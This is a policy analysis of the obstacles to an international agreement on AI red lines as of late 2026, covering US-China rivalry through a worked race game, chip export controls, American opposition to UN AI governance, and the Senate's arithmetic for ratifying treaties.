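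Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The largest openly available models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its developer could not prove to other states that every copy was gone. It is therefore far easier to stop people from training such a model than to contain it afterwards.

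Better methods also erode any limit on training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, over the 2.2 years that a typical treaty in the table took from mandate to text, it would fall by a factor of

3^2.2 ≈ 11

and over the 4.6 years from first proposal, by a factor of about 157. A limit that was strict when a diplomat first suggested it could be almost meaningless by the time of adoption. Negotiators could deal with some of this by letting a technical body lower the limit without a new treaty, but Barnett expects monitoring to become infeasible at some point, for instance if a single consumer chip were enough.

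Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return and recommends acting early for that reason. This is reasonable when a loss would be irreversible, but it cannot justify any particular deadline, including the end of 2026. The argument also applies only to red lines that depend on controlling training or the spread of models. Governments could ban social scoring, or letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, as easily in 2030 as now, unless they had come to depend on the practice by then.

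Several of Barnett's recommendations need no treaty. Governments could trace existing chips, require location tracking in new ones, fund research on monitoring, and make developers report dangerous capabilities. These steps would preserve the option of a later agreement at relatively low cost, and a few governments could start without the others.

### Quicker legal routes

Some international lawyers have also looked for faster routes than a comprehensive treaty. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in September that technology leaders' warnings about AI demanded urgent international legal efforts. The quickest option is to apply existing law. In response to the Global Call, an article in the online journal Just Security points to existing international law, non-binding norms and accountability mechanisms that apply to any technology.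 In Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh had earlier described how experts issue statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, with AI to be covered next.

Experts can write statements on how existing treaties apply to AI without a mandate, and governments can endorse them one at a time. This approach works best where a prohibition already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires its parties to prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory, and the parties could declare that this duty covers AI systems that help people make such weapons. The approach works badly for self-replicating AI because no existing treaty has a rule on it to interpret.

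Negotiators could also take on a single problem. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, a law article from May 2026, argues for targeted agreements on the grounds that a narrower subject leaves states less to disagree about. Its example is armed conflict, and it describes autonomous weapons as especially ripe for regulation. The Geneva conference six months later showed that a narrow subject is not enough to produce an agreement in a forum where opponents have a veto.

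Under a framework convention, states first accept general duties and then fill in the details through protocols (Villalobos and Maas, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, 2024). *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposed something similar, a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate. The ozone treaties are the best precedent. In March 1985, governments adopted a framework convention that set no binding limits on chemicals, and two and a half years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did. States can usually agree on a framework convention sooner because it requires little of them, but AI red lines would probably be in a later protocol.

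The Security Council can move faster than any of these because it can impose obligations on every UN member without ratification. In April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for such a resolution, it required all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For AI red lines, all five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, would have to vote in favor or abstain.

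## Rivalry between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a treaty without both countries would not cover most of the systems that worry the Global Call's signatories. A common explanation for the lack of an agreement is that neither government will accept limits because each fears losing to the other.

### The argument

The argument from rivalry is based on the premise that AI will determine which country is more powerful. If it does, a country that limits its AI development will lose ground to one that doesn't. Neither government trusts the other to limit its development, so neither will accept a binding agreement.

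American leaders talk as if AI will decide which country is more powerful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that President Donald Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in the AI race. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity favoured the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, which were often not the countries that led in inventing them. If AI is similar, a lead of a few months in frontier models matters much less than both governments seem to think.

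Countries would give up more by accepting some red lines than others. A country gives up almost nothing by keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. It could give up much more by banning systems that improve themselves without authorisation, because a developer that lets AI do its research may move faster than one that has to wait for approval.

The weakest part of the argument from rivalry is the claim that distrust leads the two countries to refuse a binding agreement, because distrust is also a reason to want one with checks on compliance. Distrust blocks an agreement only if those checks are poor, or if a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded.

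### A model of the race

A simple game shows how the incentive to race depends on the danger of racing. Suppose two states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 6. If at least one races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with −30. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets −5, while if both race, each gets 5. These numbers are invented for illustration.

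A state that races alone can then expect

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−30) = 10 − 40p

and the other payoffs follow in the same way.

| What happens | Expected payoff to the state | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 10 − 40p | 8 | 2 |
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 − 35p | 3.25 | −2 |
| It restrains and its rival races | −5 − 25p | −6.25 | −10 |

When p is 0.05, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3.25 instead of −6.25 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get 3.25 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

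When p is 0.2, a state does better to restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same, because racing alone has a payoff of only 2. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better to race. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it trusts the other to do so. At p = 0.1, racing alone and joint restraint have the same payoff, 6. Below that, a state does better to race even if it expects its rival to restrain itself.

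We can also work out how much trust a state needs. If it thinks its rival will restrain with probability q, then at p = 0.2 restraint is the better choice when

6q − 10(1 − q) > 2q − 2(1 − q)

which means that q must be more than two-thirds. At p = 0.5, about 24% would be enough.

At p = 0.05, a treaty would have to impose a penalty worth more than 2 on a state that raced alone, whereas at p = 0.2 it would only have to assure each state that the other was likely to comply. The disagreement among experts about p therefore matters a great deal.

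The result also depends on how much a lone winner gains. If that gain were 20 instead of 10, the payoff from racing alone would be 20 − 50p, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma up to p = 0.28. Someone who believes that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the world could therefore want to race even at a one-in-four chance of catastrophe.

The model uses the same p for one racer as for two, although two racers would probably cut more corners. It treats the states as equals, even though the United States is ahead, and leaves out the private companies that make most of the decisions. It also omits sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to use or threaten against a rival that comes close to dominance.

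Restraint would be easier if the two states faced the choice repeatedly. If p = 0.05 and each state would respond to any racing by racing forever after, both would do better to restrain as long as they valued each round at least (8 − 6)/(8 − 3.25), or about 42%, as much as the one before it. But leaders who think the first winner will stay ahead permanently don't expect many more rounds.

A country can keep AI out of nuclear command and otherwise develop it as fast as it likes. A model in which a state can only restrain or race leaves out this option, which is its most important omission for red lines.

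### What published models add

Researchers have built more detailed models of AI races, and they disagree about which kind of race this is. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of a disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. More teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because they can see how close the race is and take more risks.

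In the assurance game, by contrast, information about what the rival intends to do helps, whereas Armstrong and colleagues modelled information about the rival's progress. Governments that want to reassure each other may therefore do better to share safety methods and incident warnings than details of their latest models.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff. When powerful AI is close and the risk is moderate, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off being careful. When the risk is low enough, though, speed is better for everyone and regulation does harm. The table excludes this low-risk case because its payoff for joint racing never exceeds 5. Officials who reject limits on AI may simply think the payoff for joint racing is above 6.

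Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), come closest to denying that rivalry prevents agreement. They argue that the assumptions that make superhuman AI worth racing for, such as a decisive military advantage, also make the race extremely dangerous. The race would then be a "trust dilemma", or assurance game, in which each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. This seems right if leaders believe in both the advantage and the danger. A leader who believes only in the advantage is still in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever the other state did, and one such leader is enough to make both states race.

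### What the two governments have agreed

The clearest commitment so far came before Trump's return to office, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it was political and included no means of verification. China's consent was new, as the United States, Britain and France had already promised the same in 2022.

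Officials from the two countries had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which suggests that rivals can have competitive reasons to discuss safety.

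During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

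Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

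The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House. Trump, however, was reluctant to add guardrails and gave preserving American leadership as his reason, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is direct evidence for the rivalry explanation, from one of the moments when the two leaders could have agreed on more.

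Both governments had scheduled the next exchange for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November for about an hour. Press accounts describe what the leaders said about AI but mention no separate session of the dialogue or agreed testing methods.

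The day after the meeting, Bessent announced something closer to a red line. He told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

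There are reasons for caution, however. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but mentions no joint commitment on military decisions. The words "major" and "involved" are also vague. For example, an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few minutes counts as involved.

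The United States and China have gone furthest on the red lines that restrict their competition least, as we would expect if rivalry were the main obstacle. They agreed on nuclear decisions first, then perhaps on major military operations, and not at all on limits to the development of frontier models. But nuclear decisions are also easier to define than most other subjects of red lines, which could also explain the pattern. And rivalry does little to explain why the two countries have no agreement on AI that copies itself without authorisation, since neither would obviously gain from building it.

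### China's positions and proposals

China presents itself as the power that wants international rules. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for human control, risk-based testing, and a larger voice for developing countries. It also opposes exclusive blocs and using technological monopolies to hold other countries back, an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

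China has also joined AI initiatives led by other countries. It signed the declarations at the AI summits in Britain in 2023 and Paris in 2025, though the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. After the Washington summit, China spoke warmly of the new bilateral talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

China gives up little by taking these positions. None of the documents sets a binding prohibition, and Li's proposed organisation was mainly about cooperation and access to AI. On autonomous weapons, China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A country that is behind has less to lose from general restraint than the leader, and calls for fairer access to AI are popular with developing countries.

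China's current support may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of what China would do if the United States agreed to a binding text. Because of American opposition, China has not had to choose between such a text and its own freedom of action. The United States may have been in the same position when it supported a forest convention early on.

### Chips, distillation and the American lead

Both governments restrict what the other can buy, even while their leaders hold talks. The United States first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, and has changed the rules repeatedly since. In November 2026, Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls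 again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

China controls the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. It restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and at the Washington summit the two sides were still discussing how to restore normal shipments.

Chip controls make an agreement less attractive to the United States, because they let it slow China down without accepting limits itself. They also give China a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep it behind. In principle, Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint that it could verify. But a consultant at the Shenzhen summit said the governments might prefer to start with farm trade, which is much less contentious than AI and chips (Ng, 2026,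 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The countries also argue about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and the dispute is about whether competitors may use it without permission.

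In the race model, distillation makes winning worth less if it lets the follower copy the leader cheaply. If a lone racer's prize falls from 10 to 8, for example, the payoff from racing alone becomes 8 − 38p, and the game becomes an assurance game once p is above about 0.05, half the earlier threshold. In practice, resentment over the accusations and pressure on American companies to keep their models and methods secret work against any such effect.

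The American lead in models is short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, and the gap was still months long late in the year. The gap in chips is larger, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. The United States could lose a seven-month lead by pausing alone for a year, but a ban on particular behaviours would not require nearly as long a pause.

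### Why Washington and Moscow could sign treaties

Rival powers can reach binding agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In 1963, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972, they limited missile defences and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Each was preparing at the time to fight a nuclear war with the other, so their relationship was worse than the one between the United States and China today.

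Rough equality in nuclear arms made the 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union possible. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up once an international authority had taken control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. By 1972, the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it permanently behind.

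In its 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union, the United States still refused to limit a technology in which it was ahead, missiles that carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. The Soviet Union deployed its own versions within a few years, and American planners then worried that these could destroy American missiles on the ground. A country that refuses to limit a technology in which it leads may regret it, but probably only after its rival has caught up.

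China applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons today. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It would have a similar objection to a cap on the capability or compute of AI models if the cap left the United States ahead.

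Most red lines are not caps of this kind. A ban on AI that escapes human control would barely change the two countries' ranking, so the 1963 test ban is a more encouraging precedent than the missile agreements. But China, which carried out its first nuclear test a year later, refused to join the test ban.

Two other conditions that helped governments agree to limit missiles are harder to reproduce for AI. Governments could count missile launchers by satellite, but AI models are much harder to check from outside. Limiting missiles also saved governments money, because missiles cost money and earned none, whereas limits on AI could reduce companies' revenue and countries' economic growth.

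Washington and Moscow also took smaller steps that resemble those of 2026. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, weeks before the test ban, though the Cuban missile crisis had given them a reason for both. In 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that could set off a nuclear weapon. The new AI channel has a similar purpose but no published list of events that require a warning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency, which is a good reason to build the channel even if no treaty follows.

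### Is the race partly a story?

Some critics think the race is partly a story told by people who gain from it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety, even if no country was seriously racing.

Companies have cited the rivalry to argue for quite different policies, each of which would benefit the company proposing it. In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition from China when it asked the American government for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. Nvidia has used the same rivalry to argue for selling chips to China, on the grounds that Chinese developers would otherwise stop depending on American technology. These commercial interests are a reason to discount what the companies say about the race, but they do not show that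 the companies are wrong.

The evidence on China's aims is mixed. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI across the economy, which looks more like an effort to spread a general-purpose technology than a race to build superhuman AI. Yet DeepSeek and other Chinese companies openly aim for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Chinese state is probably not putting its full weight behind a race to superhuman AI, but there is real commercial competition.

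Exaggerated claims about a rival can still affect what a government does. In the late 1950s, many American politicians said that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Similarly, in the assurance game at p = 0.2, a government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint will race, even if the rival was ready to hold back.

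Governments may also use rivalry as an excuse to refuse rules they would reject anyway. Without it, Trump's September argument for preserving American leadership would be much weaker. But in Shenzhen he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), an objection that does not depend on China. His administration would probably refuse a binding agreement even then, though it might find a narrow political one easier to accept.

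Other governments could still agree on red lines without the United States and China, but the rivalry also gives them less reason to do so, because most frontier developers would be outside the agreement.

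## United States opposition to international AI rules

The American government opposes international rules on AI partly because of its rivalry with China. Since February 2025, it has also argued that such rules would stifle innovation, infringe on national sovereignty and give the UN too large a role. Its opposition could explain why there is no binding agreement. This opposition may be the policy of one administration, which a different election result would have changed, or it may reflect habits and rules that constrain any American president.

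### The record from Paris to New York

The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though about 60 countries, including China, did. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, but he still asked for international rules that would help the technology grow.

The United States also let the UN's scientific panel on AI and Global Dialogue pass by consensus in August 2025. On the same day, it cast the only vote against a resolution on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which passed 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The administration was therefore willing to oppose a resolution alone, but did not do so over the AI bodies.

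Within a month, the United States took a much harder position. On 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call, the Security Council debated AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States would "totally reject" all efforts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The administration would not discuss prohibitions on AI, although a day earlier President Donald Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance.

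In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

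The same month, governments met in New Delhi for the AI summit where the Global Call's organisers had hoped they would first endorse red lines. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, repeated that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and criticised the UN Global Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear". But the United States joined the closing declaration, which relied on voluntary measures and contained no prohibitions.

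The United States took part only at working level when the Dialogue met in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 and said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. Kratsios replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it through a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

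### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Trump's own remarks varied more than his officials' did. On 13 September, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (quoted in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). Nine days later, he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump attributed the warnings to the same people who had warned about climate change, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). He also promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)).

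Before his talks with Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing guardrails anyway. Two days later, Trump said there would be no "brakes" on AI and compared fears about AI to other supposed "hoaxes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for not cooperating with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

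By early November, Trump sounded more accommodating. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage very carefully.

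Reports differ on what Trump said next in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and, in Spanish, Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) have "globalist regulation". The two phrases sound alike, and "globalist" fits his UN speech better. The difference matters because someone who opposes only globalist regulation could still accept strict American laws. But in both English versions Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so he probably wouldn't welcome an international prohibition either way.

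Trump's position changed less between September and November than the contrast between "hoaxes" and "guardrails" suggests. He had already mentioned guardrails in Ireland, and the condition about China did not change. He became more willing to admit that AI has risks, and after meeting Xi he said that both wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He did not withdraw his objection to global rules.

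### The administration's reasons

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that policies based on speculative risks make markets less competitive, entrench the largest companies, and keep developing countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential, in his view, governments left unrealised for decades. His argument raises a reasonable worry about licensing, which the Global Call's organisers favour and which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but it is a much weaker objection to keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

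The administration also appeals to sovereignty, and Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local". But the United States could protect its sovereignty by staying out of a treaty, without opposing talks among other countries. The administration may be more worried that foreign rules will reach American companies, as the EU AI Act already does. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in Brussels in April 2026 that European regulation was pushing American firms away.

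Neither the UN's scientific panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anyone, but advisory bodies sometimes lead to treaties. Governments set up the UN's climate science panel in 1988 and adopted a climate convention in 1992. The Global Call's organisers hoped that the Dialogue would produce a list of red lines. US distrust of the UN and Kratsios's warning about "drift" therefore make sense for a government that does not want to end up with binding rules.

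The administration also worries that China would shape the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to influence international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In Trump's first term, however, the same worry was a reason to take part. The United States backed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and in 2020 it joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments, partly to offer an alternative to China's approach. Kratsios, already a White House technology official, supported both. Staying out also leaves China more room to shape the rules. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026.

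The administration also doubts that AI poses an existential risk. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in his 2025 speech, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. A government that thinks this will see the drawbacks of red lines but few benefits.

The administration seems willing to sign texts that promote AI or address harms it already recognises, but not texts that restrict frontier developers, even when these are voluntary for governments. In June, it joined 34 other countries in a statement on growth through AI, and it was part of the G7 summit whose leaders promised coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Helberg also said the administration was discussing cooperation on cyberattacks and deepfakes. But it later stayed out of Macron's non-binding Paris Declaration, which suggests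 that distrust of the UN is not the main reason for its opposition, since the declaration involved only a small group of countries.

The United States' opposition to international AI rules matches its policy at home. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The order also rules out mandatory licensing. Because the administration won't impose such duties under its own law, it is unlikely to accept them under a treaty, whoever drafts it.

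### What the United States can block

The vote on the scientific panel shows that the United States cannot stop the General Assembly from acting. But it has a veto in the Security Council, and it can block decisions wherever states work by consensus, as it and Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons. The G20 also works by consensus, and the United States chairs it in 2026. Britain plans to make common AI standards central to its G20 presidency in 2027, and will need American consent for them.

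Other states could draft a treaty without the United States, as they did on landmines, but it would leave out most large-scale AI computing. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A treaty joined by every other country would therefore cover about a quarter of that power, or about a tenth if China also stayed out. Members could still regulate what foreign companies sell to them, as the EU does, but they could not stop an American company from training a prohibited system in the United States.

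American companies also design most of the advanced chips used to train these models, which gives Washington some control over AI in other countries. The export rule of November 2026, for example, covers data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Members of a treaty could use similar controls against states that broke it, but only with American help. The administration does not object to every international restriction on AI, since it imposes some itself.

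### What the Biden administration signed and what it avoided

The case for blaming the current leadership rests on its sharp contrast with President Joe Biden's administration. Under Biden, the United States signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors, and signed the Council of Europe's convention that September. In November, it brought government AI safety institutes together in San Francisco. In December, it presided over a Security Council meeting on AI at which many speakers called for international cooperation, as Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) records. The Stimson Center noted that the American statement to the Council nine months later differed in tone.

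By September 2026, the United States was unusually isolated in opposing AI rules. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without government ground rules. If most governments and the previous American administration wanted some international rules, the 2024 presidential election appears to have been decisive in preventing a binding agreement.

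The Biden administration agreed to very few prohibitions. The UN resolution it sponsored in March 2024 encouraged safe AI but created no duties. At home, it began with voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. The executive order that followed required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but did not forbid them to build anything. In the negotiations on the Council of Europe convention, American officials pressed to keep private companies outside its main obligations, which is partly why each party may choose how to deal with companies. On the military use of AI, the administration promoted a political declaration instead of a treaty.

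The clearest red line the Biden administration accepted, human control over nuclear decisions, did not restrict any company. The Biden and Trump administrations therefore differ greatly on declarations, institutions and scientific cooperation, but much less on binding limits for frontier AI.

### American presidents and treaties

Earlier presidents also stayed out of treaties whose aims they supported. In 1994, Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. Three years later, he refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty after other governments rejected exceptions the American military wanted, including one for Korea. Barack Obama and Biden restricted the use of mines outside Korea, but neither joined the treaty. The military's use for mines mattered more than the presidents' general sympathy for a ban.

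Clinton signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, but the Senate later rejected it. Under the Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The table shows how eight treaties fared under this rule. The last column counts years from the American signature, or from adoption for the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of greenhouse gases.

| Treaty | President at the vote | Senate vote | For–against | Years waited |
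|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Reagan | Mar 1988 | 83–0 | 0.5 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Reagan | May 1988 | 93–5 | 0.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Clinton | Apr 1997 | 74–26 | 4.3 |
| Nuclear test ban | Clinton | Oct 1999 | 48–51 | 3.1 |
| Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads | George W. Bush | Mar 2003 | 95–0 | 0.8 |
| New START on nuclear arms | Obama | Dec 2010 | 71–26 | 0.7 |
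| Disability rights convention | Obama | Dec 2012 | 61–38 | 3.3 |
| Kigali Amendment | Biden | Sept 2022 | 69–27 | 5.9 |

These examples are selective and omit treaties that presidents signed but the Senate never voted on, such as the biodiversity convention. The disability convention is especially discouraging for supporters of AI red lines. It drew heavily on existing American law and many veterans' groups supported it, but it still fell five votes short, partly because opponents said it threatened sovereignty.

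After the 2024 election, Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats in the Senate. If all 100 senators had voted and the 47 in the Democratic caucus had backed a treaty on AI, it would still have needed

67 − 47 = 20

A treaty would need at least twenty Republican votes in the Senate. The Kigali Amendment won 21, with strong support from American manufacturers, and New START won 13. Twenty is therefore possible, but a treaty that restricted the leading American AI companies would have to be popular with Republicans or with much of the industry.

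Presidents can make executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without a two-thirds Senate vote. Most American international agreements now take this form. The Obama administration joined a convention on mercury this way in 2013 because it could meet the obligations under existing law. A president could probably also use an executive agreement to make a promise about the government's own conduct, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. A ban on what private developers may build would be harder, because the president would usually need Congress to pass a law to enforce it.

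Executive agreements are also easy to leave. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without asking the Senate. Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. Other governments would have reason to doubt an American promise on AI that might last only until the next election.

### What another president could have delivered by 2026

If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, and China, the AI companies and Congress had behaved much as they did, her administration would almost certainly have voted for the UN's scientific panel. It would probably also have sent senior officials to Geneva and joined the two declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, because they resemble texts that Biden had signed.

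Under a Harris administration, a political agreement on a few narrow red lines would have been a realistic goal. Human control over nuclear weapons was the obvious place to start, because four nuclear powers had already endorsed it. A commitment not to deploy AI that helps people make biological weapons might have followed, though governments would have been tempted to add the exception they had accepted in Seoul for adequately mitigated risks. The Global Call's broader examples, such as a ban on self-improving systems, would have met resistance even in a sympathetic White House, because Harris would still have had to worry about the American lead over China.

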